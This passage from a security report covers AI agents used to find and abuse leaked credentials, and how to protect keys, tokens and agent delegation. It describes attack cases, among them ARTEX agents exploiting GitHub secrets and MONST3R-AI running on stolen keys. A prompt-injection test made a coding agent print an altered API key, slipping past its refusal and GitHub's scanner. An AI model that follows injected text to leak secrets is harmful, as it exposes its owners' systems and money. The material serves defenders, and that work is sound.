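Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets that programmers had left in public code. Such a secret works like a password for a service principal. Because the secrets were public, the attackers did not have to break into a supplier to get them.

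Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes an intrusion in which an agent searched GitHub, found a secret and used it to sign in to Microsoft's identity provider as a service principal. Five minutes after starting the search, the agent was copying data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's store for keys and passwords. When one batch of requests failed because they named the wrong API version, the agent successfully resent them with the right version about 28 seconds later.

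The same kind of error had protected the SQL databases from JADEPUFFER in June. The two cases show that defenders can't count on such errors lasting, but they don't establish that attackers' agents improved over those months, because the attackers, services and tools were different.

The activity went beyond one company. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that from 28 October Microsoft saw a single internet address use valid application credentials to sign in to several tenants. In one case the attackers stole more credentials, copied data from secret stores and storage accounts, and misused the victim's Azure AI services. They also tried to steal the tokens that web applications use to authenticate.

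The search took place on GitHub, so the victim's logs did not show it. The first available record was the service principal's sign-in from a new address, at most five minutes before the theft began.

*500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub* (Arghire, 2026) reports that public GitHub code contained more than 500,000 working credentials that attackers could find. Programmers exposed roughly 200,000 of them after GitHub turned on a default check meant to block uploads containing secrets.

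### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

In September 2026, Google's threat analysts described the largest theft by number of credentials. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that a group seeking money used a team of AI agents to collect thousands of third-party credentials in less than six hours. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, called it a mass exploitation campaign, which suggests the agents started without a credential and entered through software flaws, as JADEPUFFER did at Langflow. If so, the earliest sign would have been an attempt to exploit a flaw rather than an unusual login.

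The number of stolen credentials is a poor measure of harm, because some may have expired or allowed very little, and a single administrator's key can be more useful to an intruder than all the rest. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents also used exposed third-party credentials.

### Old failures or new attacks?

On one reading, AI has little to do with these cases. Leaked secrets, suppliers with too much access and unmonitored service accounts were problems long before language models. Sysdig said none of JADEPUFFER's methods were "novel or sophisticated", and IntelFusions notes that Storm-0940 relied on a technique it had used for years. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the framework, and says they did so to speed up their existing work. If this reading is right, companies can protect themselves with measures they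 already know.

The other reading is that AI has changed attacks enough to defeat defences that used to be adequate. The two main arguments for it are that AI makes attacks faster and that AI systems collect many credentials in one place.

#### Speed

Help Net Security's article argues that the time between a leak and its first abuse is what has changed. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, sponsored the article and employs its author. The five-minute case doesn't quite support the claim, because the five minutes are counted from when the agent began its search, and the secret could have been public for a day or for years before that.

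Five-minute attacks were already happening by 2023, when researchers at Palo Alto Networks described a campaign called EleKtra-Leak. It used ordinary automation to find Amazon cloud keys on GitHub and put them to use within five minutes of the leak. A short script could also try to delete 100 storage accounts in seven minutes without a language model.

An ordinary script, however, does only what its author planned for. EleKtra-Leak looked for one kind of key and used it to mine cryptocurrency. The agent in Microsoft's case found a secret, worked out what it gave access to and corrected a failed request, all without human involvement. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, lists three signs of such an attack: quick decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly found credentials.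 The last two used to require a skilled person.

GitGuardian's research supports the point about flexibility. Of the roughly 45 AI attack frameworks it counted, including variants, only four had a built-in secrets scanner. The rest rely on general abilities, such as running commands and fetching web pages, which GitGuardian found to be enough.

Intruders can also use agents to map access. The FBI's ARTEX notice describes agents that tested stolen Azure credentials to find out what each one allowed, using checks that lasted less than a second. An auditor may spend days answering the same question. The intruder's map covers only what the stolen credentials can reach, but it is always up to date.

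The invented invoice assistant shows what this does to a defender's schedule. Suppose an intruder steals the credential for the cloud role, which can read 12 secrets, and works at the pace of JADEPUFFER's busiest 35 minutes, or one operation every 14 seconds. The number of operations before someone revokes the credential is the response time divided by 14 seconds:

| Time until revocation | Operations possible | Secrets read |
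|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4 | 4 |
| 2 minutes 48 seconds | 12 | All 12 |
| 20 minutes | 85 | All 12 |
| 1 hour | 257 | All 12 |

Cutting the response time from an hour to 20 minutes would be a large improvement for most companies, but it would not save any secrets. If the role could read only one secret, the intruder would get only that one, however fast the attack. A fast attack therefore weakens defences that depend on a person reacting, but has much less effect on limits on permissions.

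Earlier in 2026, a group called Storm-2949 took over several employees' accounts and used them to try to add its own credential to a service principal (Microsoft, 2026). The attempt failed because the accounts lacked the necessary permission. The group still went on to compromise three more user accounts and copy files from victims' cloud storage.

The evidence that AI lets unskilled people carry out these attacks is weaker. The FBI states that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations, which is plausible because the tool takes its goals in plain language. But the six groups in Microsoft's report already had methods for ARTEX to speed up, and Storm-0940 has been active since 2021, so their success is little evidence of what a beginner could do.

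#### Orchestrators that hold many credentials

An orchestrator holds its agents' credentials, so an intruder who takes control of it can expect to find several credentials in one place. A supplier that runs agents for many customers holds even more credentials. Drift's tokens gave intruders access to the data of hundreds of companies because one supplier stored the tokens together.

The ConnectWise case shows that this problem doesn't depend on AI. A backup service also needs broad access to each customer's data, and that access gave the intruder the same advantage. Drift's language abilities made no difference to the theft either, since any product with the same tokens would have been just as useful to the thief.

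AI does increase the number of such products and the access they ask for. An assistant is more helpful if it can read email and files as well as a calendar, so its maker has a reason to request broad scopes and its user to grant them, as the Vercel employee did with one click. AI also gives intruders new places to look. The Hacker News reports that TeamPCP, a criminal group that hides credential-stealing programs in widely used software packages, has begun to target AI coding assistants and tamper with their workspaces.

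The first reading explains the causes better. Every case with a clear route involved a flaw or a credential that would have been dangerous in 2015. The second is right about the time available, so a company that tolerated a known weakness because it expected to catch an intruder within a few hours can no longer count on doing so.

### The cases side by side

These cases are not a representative sample, because they include only intrusions that someone detected, investigated and chose to publish. Many of the publishers also sell security products. Microsoft supplied much of the evidence for 2026 and has the most visibility into its own cloud, which helps explain why so many of the stolen identities are service principals. Fast attacks are also more newsworthy than slow ones. Intruders gained privileged access in under three hours in some of the ARTEX attacks, but no average is available for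 comparison.

AI's role is also hard to measure. The FBI notes that ARTEX sometimes leaves its own name in a victim's logs, which makes those attacks easy to recognize. If the attacker removes such traces, the attack may look like the work of a person with a good script. Investigators could also see AI where there was none. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, strongly suspected that AI had helped the company's intruder work faster, but speed alone can't establish that.

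For Vercel, Langflow and the six-hour campaign, the last column gives the record that the intruder's route should have left.

| Case | First access | Hops | Time | Harm | Earliest unusual record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Salesloft's GitHub account | Drift's cloud environment, customers' OAuth tokens, Salesforce | Months of preparation, then at least 10 days of theft | Data of possibly more than 700 organizations, including other credentials | Guest user added on GitHub; for customers, Drift's token used from a new address |
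| Vercel | OAuth token held by Context.ai | Employee's Google account, Vercel account, internal environments | March to April 2026 | Some customers' environment variables | Employee's "Allow All" grant |
| JADEPUFFER, Langflow | Software flaw, no credential | Credentials from the server, further systems, database | Made public in July 2026 | Encrypted settings, deleted tables, ransom demand | Request that exploited the flaw |
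| JADEPUFFER, Azure | Service principal | Second service principal in the same tenant | About 18 hours | Most of the targeted storage accounts deleted | First listing of resources, about 16 hours before the deletions |
| ConnectWise | Cloud Backup's application identities | Customers' tenants, then new credentials and roles in some | Under 3 hours to privileged access in some of the group's attacks | Unknown number of tenants entered; services offline for days | Application sign-in from a new address; at eight organizations, failed logons from 10 October |
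| Secret on GitHub | Leaked application secret | Service principal, secret store | 5 minutes | Data copied from the secret store | Service principal's sign-in from a new address |
| Six-hour campaign | Probably software flaws | Third-party credentials on the victims' systems | Under 6 hours | Thousands of credentials | Attempt to exploit a flaw |

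## Choosing and protecting API keys, tokens and service accounts

Salesforce accepted the stolen Drift tokens from the intruder's machines because a bearer token works from anywhere. A company can choose credentials that are harder to steal, expire sooner or work only for their rightful holder, but these all take more work to manage than a plain API key. The right choice for each connection between services depends on what the receiving service accepts and how much a thief could do before anyone noticed.

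### How each kind of credential works

#### Static API keys

An administrator creates the key on the provider's website and copies it into a configuration file or, better, a secret store. The program reads the key when it starts. To replace the key, someone creates a new one, installs it everywhere the old one was used, and then deletes the old one.

A static key takes almost no effort to set up, but it offers no protection against theft. Replacing it is harder, because a program that still uses a forgotten copy of the old key can break, so people tend to put it off. Anthropic lets an organization set a maximum lifetime for its keys, which rules out keys that never expire.

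#### Short-lived access tokens

The program proves its identity to an identity provider, receives a token that lasts perhaps an hour, and repeats the process before it expires. A copied token works only until it expires, so one found in last month's log is useless.

The weak point is any password or refresh token that the program stores to prove its identity. The company also has to keep the identity provider running, because every program that depends on it stops working soon after the provider goes down.

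#### Workload identity

Cloud platforms issue workload identities for their own services. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for issuing them across platforms, and SPIRE is software that implements it:

1. A SPIRE component on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is running on.
2. The invoice assistant's software asks that component for an identity, without presenting a password.
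3. The component finds out from the operating system which program is asking and compares the answer with a list that an administrator has approved.
4. If the two match, the software receives a short-lived identity document, which SPIRE renews automatically.

The document can be a signed text token, which works as a bearer token, or a certificate with a private key.

Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes what a customer must set up before a program can exchange its identity token for access to Claude models. An administrator registers the identity provider, creates a service account and writes a rule that connects them. Anthropic checks the token's signature and the rule at each exchange.

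By default, Anthropic accepts an identity token only once if it has a serial number. A thief who copies the token after the program has used it cannot use it. If the thief uses it first, the program's own attempt fails and leaves an error in the account's authentication history, which gives the owner a warning.

Workload identity leaves no stored key to steal, but it does not help against an intruder who can run code as the program, because the intruder can request an identity just as the program does. It is also weaker when the rules for which workloads to accept are too broad. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* recommends exact matches, although it allows rules that end in a wildcard. A rule that accepts every code repository in a company also accepts any repository an employee creates later.

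Setting up workload identity takes longer than copying an API key. If the program's environment contains an API key, Anthropic's client library uses it instead of workload identity, so a company that configures workload identity but forgets to remove the old key will keep using the key.

#### Sender-constrained tokens

One way to tie a token to its holder's private key is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP):

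1. The program creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. It sends the public key to the identity provider along with a signed proof, and the provider writes a fingerprint of that key into the access token.
3. For each request, the program signs a new proof that covers the address, the type of request, the time and the token.
4. The receiving service checks that the signature is valid, the key matches the fingerprint and the proof is recent.

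Mutual TLS (Transport Layer Security) does the same job at the level of the encrypted connection. Normally only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the program also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key. The identity provider can write the certificate's fingerprint into the token, and the service checks that fingerprint against the certificate on the connection.

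With both methods, a token copied from a log or a support record is useless without the private key. Neither method helps if the thief also takes that key, or if an intruder controls the program and has it sign requests. Special hardware can prevent the key from being copied, but an intruder on the same machine can still use it.

The main drawback is that both the client and the server must support the method. DPoP adds a signature to every request. Mutual TLS requires someone to issue and renew certificates, and any proxy that decrypts the traffic must pass on the certificate details.

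OpenAI's *Configure workload identity federation with X.509 certificates* describes an option that gives only partial protection. The program presents a certificate to obtain a token, then presents the token and an accepted certificate with each API request, so an outsider who has only the token cannot use it. But OpenAI does not tie the token to the certificate, so a thief with another certificate that OpenAI accepts for the same customer could use it. OpenAI also does not check lists of revoked certificates in this process, so after a certificate theft, the customer has to change its own rules or trusted certificates.

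#### Which thefts each kind stops

The column for workload identity assumes that the program ends up with an ordinary bearer token, as it does with Anthropic.

| What the thief does | Static key | Short-lived token | Workload identity | Sender-constrained token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a copy in an old log | Succeeds unless the owner has replaced the key | Fails after expiry | Fails after expiry | Fails |
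| Copies a live credential and uses it elsewhere | Succeeds until replacement | Succeeds until expiry | Succeeds until expiry | Fails without the private key |
| Steals a stored secret | Gets the key itself | Can often request new tokens | Finds none | Needs the private key |
| Runs code as the program | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Steers the agent by prompt injection | Can succeed | Can succeed | Can succeed | Can succeed |

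The last two rows are the same for every kind of credential because the rightful holder sends the request in those attacks. Only limits on what the agent may do can protect against them.

### Which model providers accept workload identity

Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) announced the method's general availability on 17 June 2026. It covers the whole Claude API, including the functions for managing an organization. Access tokens can last from one minute to 24 hours. The default is one hour, though the setup form suggests ten minutes.

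OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* limits access tokens to one hour, and an access token never outlives the identity token exchanged for it. Anthropic allows up to twice the identity token's remaining life, so an identity token with ten minutes left can produce an access token that lasts 20. OpenAI's administrative functions still require an admin API key, so a customer who automates them can't eliminate static keys entirely. Workload identity is in beta for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

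Google's *Using Gemini API keys* describes "authorization keys", each of which acts as a particular service account and works only for Gemini by default. Google also blocks keys it detects as leaked. These keys are safer than Google's older ones, but each is still a secret string that the customer has to store. Google notes that requests made with these keys don't appear in the service account's usage metrics, so an administrator who relies on those metrics would miss those requests.

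Google Cloud recommended in 2025 that customers using Gemini on Vertex AI, its platform for businesses, keep API keys for testing and use "application default credentials" in production. These let software on Google's cloud use the identity the platform gives it. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, offers workload identity on request (*Workload Identity Federation*).

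### How long a stolen credential stays useful

If a thief copies a credential at a random moment in its lifetime *L*, the copy remains usable for *L*/2 on average. That is 45 days for a key replaced every 90 days, and 30 minutes for a one-hour token. The 45-day figure assumes that someone deletes the old key at each replacement. Otherwise, the copy can work indefinitely.

Half an hour is still a long time in an automated attack. At JADEPUFFER's busiest pace, an intruder with the assistant's cloud role needs 168 seconds to read all 12 secrets. The chance that a copied credential has at least that long left is 1 − 168/*L*, with *L* in seconds:

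| Lifetime | Average time left | Chance of reading all 12 secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | Almost 100% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 95% |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 72% |
| 5 minutes | 2 minutes 30 seconds | 44% |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 0%, though up to 4 secrets are at risk |

Cutting a credential's lifetime from 90 days to an hour makes an old copy much less likely to work when someone finds it, but does little against an intruder who acts at once. Even shorter lifetimes do help against a fast intruder, but they require more frequent renewals and make the system less tolerant of outages.

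Real thefts also don't happen at random moments. An intruder who can read a program's memory can wait for the next renewal and steal a token with its full lifetime remaining, or steal each new token as it is issued. The averages are better for comparing two schedules than for predicting a loss.

*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) recommends that access tokens last no more than one hour. The report, NIST IR 8587, is a draft for US federal agencies and their cloud providers. It lets customers adjust the limit according to risk and other protections, such as sender constraints or stolen-token detection. For high-risk applications, it suggests considering single-use tokens.

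The draft also explains why revoking tokens early can't replace giving them short lifetimes. Many services check a token's signature themselves without asking the issuer whether the token is still valid, so they may accept a revoked token until it expires.

Short token lifetimes give no protection if someone steals the key that the identity provider uses to sign tokens, because the thief can make new ones. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend a maximum lifetime of 30 days for a signing key that a cloud company uses for several customers, three months for a key that serves one customer, and a year for a key in a system on an agency's own premises. A 30-day key stolen at a random point in its lifetime would stay usable for 15 days on average.

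### A choice for each hop

For the invoice assistant, Dana's company could reasonably choose as follows:

| Hop | Credential | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dana to the orchestrator | Company login, with a session tied to her device | A copied session fails on another computer |
| Orchestrator to the model API | Workload identity | Anthropic and OpenAI both accept it, and it removes the stored key |
| Orchestrator to the invoice tool server | One-hour token for that server only, with DPoP if the server supports it | A copy from a log is of no use |
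| Orchestrator to the payments agent | Mutual TLS with SPIFFE certificates | The company runs both ends |
| Payments agent to the payment system | Sender-constrained token that lasts a few minutes or works once | A theft here costs money directly |
| The software to the cloud service | The cloud platform's workload identity | The platform already provides it |

A static key makes sense only when the receiving service accepts nothing better. In that case, the company should give the key an expiry date and, if possible, prevent the agent from accessing it.

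### Where keys leak

Keys leak through code, configuration files, logs and web pages. Anyone who visits a page can read a key in its code, so Anthropic tells customers to call its models from their own servers.

Prompts are a newer way for keys to leak. A developer who pastes a configuration file into a chat to ask about an error may paste a key with it. The key is then in the conversation history and perhaps in several logs, and an agent that reads the conversation later could repeat it to someone else.

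In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon measured a leak that began without any mistake by the developers. For years, Google had told them that keys for services such as Google Maps were safe to put on public web pages, because the keys only identified a project for billing. But if someone later turned on Gemini in the same project, Google gave no warning that anyone with an unrestricted key could now also run the model and read files the owner had uploaded to it.

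Leon's company, Truffle Security, searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, an archive of about 700 tebibytes of public web pages, and found 2,863 working Google keys with access to Gemini. One was on a page for a Google product and had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

The count is well supported because Truffle Security checked that the keys worked. It covers only one provider and only pages in the archive, so the true number of exposed AI keys was almost certainly higher. It also excludes private files, where many keys leak. Truffle Security sells tools for finding secrets, so it has an interest in the problem, but Google accepted the finding and began blocking the exposed keys.

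Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) reports that Gemini began rejecting unrestricted keys on 19 June 2026. Google planned to reject all keys of the older type from September. A credential can gain permissions after its owner has published it, so auditors need to recheck the list of keys whenever someone turns on another service.

Criminals also take keys from developers' computers. Darktrace's *Xillen Stealer updates to version 5 to evade AI detection* describes a program that collects API keys from configuration files, along with cloud credentials and developer tool settings. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* examined one collection of stolen data and found thousands of unexpired session tokens for large technology and AI companies, but only dozens of working API keys in plain text. A single collection can't show how common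 either kind of theft is, but it suggests that a company that protects only its API keys, and not its employees' logged-in sessions, leaves a large part of the problem unaddressed.

### What thieves do with model keys

In May 2024, Sysdig reported that attackers had used stolen cloud credentials to reach large language models on victims' cloud accounts, apparently to sell the access to others. It called this theft of model access "LLMjacking" and estimated that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day.

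Victims have since reported bills on that scale. Truffle Security relays a developer's report of $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of a Gemini key being stolen, and a small business owner's report of a $10,000 bill. According to Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in*, an AI testing organization lost $600,000 in credits through a stolen API key. Most of these figures come from the victims, and people with small losses have little reason to publish them, so losses this large are possible but may not be typical.

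Some sellers now regularly resell API keys. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found one seller offering keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on criminal forums. Many potential buyers were asking each other for help with basic setup, which suggests that having a key did not make them skilled attackers.

By 2026, criminals could also buy a tool designed to run on stolen keys. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes research by the security company Bitsight, which followed thousands of posts on 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. One seller offered MONST3R-AI, which uses a language model to look for weaknesses in other people's systems. The buyer supplies stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, a budget and a list of targets. The owners of the keys pay for the scans, and the model provider's records point to them instead of the buyer.

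The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which Bitsight could not verify. Bitsight argues that the tool would be effective even if only a small share of the findings were accurate. It also expects a trade in stolen keys specifically for such scanners.

Stolen keys may become less important to the most skilled attackers. The same research found that mentions of models anyone can download and run rose sharply on these forums. An attacker who runs such a model on a rented server doesn't need a stolen key and has no account that a model provider could close. Less skilled thieves, who only want free access, would still run up bills for their victims.

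### When the agent can read its own key

Build pipelines, the automated systems that test and publish software, often hold keys for many services. Developers have begun to run AI agents in these pipelines, for instance to sort bug reports. Anyone can file a bug report on a public project, so a stranger can write text that will be read by an agent running in the same pipeline as the project's keys.

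Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) describes a flaw in how secrets were protected in the Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent in GitHub's build system. The agent ran commands in an isolated environment from which the software had removed the secrets, but its tool for reading files ran outside that environment, in a process that still held the Anthropic API key.

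In a laboratory test, Microsoft's researchers used a prompt injection to make the agent read the key and print it in a slightly altered form. Because the key was altered, the model did not refuse to reveal it, and GitHub's scanner, which looks for known key formats, did not detect it. Depending on how a project had set up the agent, an attacker could then have collected the key from a public comment or log.

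Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May by blocking the tool's access to the sensitive files. Microsoft had seen prompt injection attempts in public projects that used AI tools from several vendors, but it does not report that anyone used this flaw to steal a key.

The fix closes one route to the key, and a short-lived token would have limited the harm from others. Microsoft more broadly advises that no such agent should combine three abilities: processing text from strangers, accessing secrets or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. The invoice assistant has all three, since it reads suppliers' invoices, runs under a role that can open 12 secrets, and can start payments.

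### Keeping the secret with a broker

A credential broker is an intermediary that holds a secret and makes approved calls with it, so that the agent never has the secret. With a broker between Dana's payments agent and the payment system, a payment would work like this:

1. The payments agent sends the broker a payment request and proves its own identity, for example with a SPIFFE certificate.
2. The broker checks whether this agent may make this request.
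3. The broker adds the payment system's credential and sends the request.
4. The broker returns the result without the credential.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes two research designs that let an agent act without holding reusable credentials. MiniScope relays an agent's requests during a session without exposing any credential the agent could reuse. SUDP ties the user's approval to a standard description of one operation. A custodian holds the credentials, checks the approval and carries out only the matching operation.

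If Dana approved a payment of €9,000 to a particular supplier under SUDP, the agent could not use her approval to pay €10,000 or send the money elsewhere. SUDP would not stop her from approving a fraudulent invoice that looked genuine. An ordinary broker offers less protection, because it would carry out any payment its rules allowed, including one caused by a hidden instruction.

A broker also works only if agents cannot bypass it. A forgotten copy of the payment key in a configuration file would let an agent, or whoever steers it, skip the broker's checks.

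When a broker stops working, so does every agent that depends on it. A second copy of the broker is a safer backup than a spare key in each agent's settings, which would restore the weakness the broker was meant to remove. For payments, a delay is usually better than a fallback that skips the checks.

A breach is more serious, because an intruder who controls the broker can use every secret in it and can perhaps copy them all, as the thief did with Drift's store of tokens. The danger remains even if the broker stores no model keys. Aembit, which sells a product of this kind, acts as the identity provider that confirms the identity of its customers' software to OpenAI. Someone who took over such a provider could request tokens for any service account that trusts it.

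A company can reduce the damage by giving the payment system its own broker, storing short-lived credentials where possible, and sending the broker's logs to a system where the broker's administrators can't edit them. A broker is most worthwhile for static keys that the company can't replace and for agents that read text from strangers. If a hop already uses a sender-constrained token with narrow permissions, a broker may add more risk than it removes.

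### Separate keys, spending caps and network limits

Each agent should have its own credential for each service, with different ones for testing and production. Microsoft recommends one key per environment and workflow, and OpenAI recommends a dedicated principal for each application. If the invoice assistant's credential leaks, the company can disable it without stopping every other agent. Unusual activity is also easier to spot in a log that covers only one program. Separate credentials mean more to maintain, but workload identity reduces that work because nobody has to replace the keys by hand.

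A spending cap limits the bill from a stolen model credential. One developer reported a bill of $82,000 over 48 hours, or about $1,700 an hour. At that rate, a stolen one-hour token with 30 minutes left would cost its owner about $850, and a key with 45 days left would cost over $1.8 million if nobody noticed. A cap of $100 a day would limit the loss over those 45 days to at most $4,500.

The cap also lets a thief stop the assistant for the rest of the day, since spending at that rate would reach $100 in under four minutes. A separate cap for each agent keeps the theft of one key from stopping the other agents. The administrator should also check that the provider's limit blocks requests, since a limit that only sends an email may not stop a thief overnight.

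Network limits restrict where a credential works, so a thief elsewhere can't use a copied one even while it is valid. Anthropic and OpenAI both let customers limit requests to a list of internet addresses, and OpenAI applies the list to tokens from workload identity as well as to keys. The lists suit software that runs at fixed addresses but are harder to use with hosted build systems, whose addresses change and may also serve other customers.

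An IP allowlist can't stop an intruder working inside the company's network, and a filter on outgoing traffic may not help if it allows connections to the model provider. Application Security Standards' *Protect AI API Keys Like Production Credentials to Prevent Breach* describes a laboratory test in which Darktrace's researchers used a stolen key and Claude's ordinary file service to transfer a one-gigabyte file out.

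## Passing a user's authority to an agent and on to other agents

Protecting a credential doesn't ensure that it identifies the right principal. Even if the orchestrator keeps its token safe, the token identifies only a service account to the invoice tool server, so Dana's restriction to North invoices is lost after the first hop. To preserve that restriction, the company has to send proof of her authority with each request.

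### Three ways for an agent to act for a user

In the simplest design, the orchestrator presents Dana's token to every service it calls. The invoice system then applies her permissions and returns only North invoices. However, the assistant can also do anything else the token allows, perhaps including using her email, and the log records only Dana. If a hidden instruction in an invoice made the assistant send an email, the log would show that Dana had sent it.

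In the company's current design, the orchestrator acts only as its own service account, and the invoice system records that account no matter who made the request. This works for a nightly report that no particular user requested, but it means Dana's requests run with the service account's permissions.

The third design is delegation, in which the token names both Dana and the orchestrator. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) describes a standard way to obtain such a token.

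| Design | What the assistant can read for Dana | What the invoice system can record |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's own token | North invoices, and anything else her token allows | Dana |
| Service account | Invoices of all four regions | The service account |
| Token naming both | North invoices, if the identity provider limits the token to her permissions | Dana, with the orchestrator acting for her |

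Impersonation, in which the token names only Dana, doesn't have to give the assistant all her permissions. The identity provider can issue a new token in her name that covers one task or works only once. That would limit what the assistant can do, but the log would still name only Dana. South's paper for the OpenID Foundation recommends replacing impersonation with explicit delegation, mainly because nobody can hold the right party accountable if an agent looks exactly like its user.

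Under delegation, the permissions in the token should be those that pass three tests:

*P* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *S*

Here *U* is what the user may do, *A* is what the company lets this agent do for users, and *S* is what the agent requests for the task. Suppose Dana may read North invoices, and the assistant may read invoices from four regions and have invoices paid. The task is to summarize a North invoice. Only "read North invoices" is in all three sets. The token can't include a payment right, because Dana doesn't have one.

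The token exchange standard, RFC 8693, allows an identity provider to narrow permissions in this way but doesn't require it, so the company has to set the rule itself.

### Token exchange from Dana to the payment system

In a token exchange, a program gives the identity provider one token and receives another. The tokens in this example are signed lists of statements, called claims. Five of them matter here:

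- *sub*, the subject, is the principal for whom the work is done.
- *act*, the actor, is the principal doing the work.
- *aud* is the audience.
- *scope* is the set of permissions.
- *exp* is the expiry time.

An identity provider that applied the three tests would refuse any exchange for a payment on Dana's behalf, so the €9,000 invoice with the hidden instruction would go unpaid. To follow a payment from start to finish, suppose the company now lets Dana pay North invoices of up to €2,000 each, under a scope called "pay-north-2000". At 9:00 she asks the assistant to pay an invoice for €1,800.

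1. Dana logs in, and the orchestrator receives token 1.
2. The orchestrator sends token 1 to the identity provider as the *subject token*, which shows whom it is acting for. It adds a credential of its own as the *actor token* and asks for a token that the payments agent will accept.
3. The identity provider checks both tokens and the company's rules, then issues token 2.
4. The payments agent receives token 2 with the request. It makes the same kind of exchange, with token 2 as the subject token and its own credential as the actor token.
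5. The identity provider issues token 3, which the payments agent presents to the payment system.

| Claim | Token 1, after Dana's login | Token 2, after the orchestrator's exchange | Token 3, after the payments agent's exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| sub | Dana | Dana | Dana |
| act | None | Orchestrator | Payments agent, with the orchestrator nested inside |
| aud | Orchestrator | Payments agent | Payment system |
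| scope | read-north, pay-north-2000 | pay-north-2000 | pay-north-2000 |
| exp | 10:00 | 9:10 | 9:03 |

Before it pays, the payment system should check that:

1. the identity provider's signature is valid, so nobody has altered the claims
2. the token has not expired
3. the audience is the payment system, which rules out tokens 1 and 2
4. the scope covers this payment
5. Dana still has the right to make it
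6. the current actor is the payments agent, and the company allows that agent to pay for users.

For the fourth check, the payment system should look up the invoice's region and amount itself, because a misled payments agent could misreport either. If the token is sender-constrained, the payment system also checks that the sender holds the private key.

These tokens reduce Dana's effective authority from 17 permissions to 14: one region, a smaller payment right and the same 12 secrets. The secrets remain because the software reads them under its cloud role, without any token from Dana. The reduction also depends on the company removing the old invoice and payment permissions from the service account and the payments agent. Otherwise, a program can use its own token instead of Dana's, and the total stays at 17.

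#### Settings that can undo the benefit

The identity provider should make every program authenticate before it exchanges a token. Jones warns that otherwise anyone who steals one token can trade it for others. The provider also decides whether a token names the actor, so an administrator should inspect a real token to confirm that it names both the user and the actor.

Cancelling token 1 doesn't automatically cancel the tokens that came from it, because the standard treats each exchange as a separate event. If token 3 always lasts two minutes and the payments agent gets it just before token 2 expires at 9:10, token 3 works until 9:12, even if Dana's access ended at 9:01. The identity provider can prevent this by checking her status at every exchange.

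The scope is also broader than Dana's request, since "pay-north-2000" covers every North invoice within the limit. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a program request more detailed permissions. The orchestrator could use it to request permission for a single payment of €1,800 to one supplier, and the payment system could then reject any other payment.

### Why a tool server must not forward a token

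The invoice tool server receives a token and must then call the invoice system. Passing on the same token would avoid a token exchange, but the invoice system would have to accept tokens meant for the tool server. Anyone who copied such a token from the tool server's log could then call the invoice system directly and bypass any checks the tool server makes. The invoice system also could not easily distinguish requests from the orchestrator, the tool server and a thief.

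Giving the token both audiences is no better, because the tool server could then use it at the invoice system for requests Dana never made. This is especially dangerous if another company runs the tool server, because a break-in there would give the intruder access to Dana's company, as happened to Drift's customers.

The current Model Context Protocol specification, dated 28 July 2026, calls this forwarding token passthrough and explicitly forbids it. The orchestrator names the tool server in the "resource" field, defined in the OAuth extension RFC 8707. The protection is complete only if the identity provider supports that field, and some providers may ignore it and issue a token without the right audience. A compliant tool server must then reject the token, and developers may be tempted to switch off the check to get the connection working.

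The safe alternative is for the tool server to make its own token exchange. In Jones's example, a service trades the token it received for a new one that lasts one minute and is used at a second service. In Dana's case, the new token would have the invoice system as its audience and the tool server as the current actor.

Programs should also avoid requesting one token for several services because, under the standard, such a request covers every requested scope at every service. If the orchestrator requested "read-north" and "pay-north-2000" for both the invoice system and the payment system, it would be requesting four combinations of scope and service when it needed two. With five scopes and five services, it would request 25 combinations when it needed five.

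An assistant with many tools needs many of these exchanges. Tabata notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) that even a typical deployment can cross several systems and organizations. An identity provider at Dana's company can issue tokens for the company's own services, but another company's service may not accept them.

### Why a list of past actors is not proof

Token 3 lists the payments agent as the current actor and the orchestrator as an earlier one. A longer chain would add more names, each nested inside the last. The signature on this apparent history of who passed the task to whom proves only that the identity provider issued a token with those names in it. The orchestrator and the payments agent have not signed anything to confirm their own steps.

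The token exchange standard therefore treats earlier actors as "informational only". The payment system may base its decision on the main claims and the current actor, but not on the orchestrator's name. The list can also be misleading without any attack, because a program that exchanges a token twice to narrow it further may be listed twice even though it never passed the task on.

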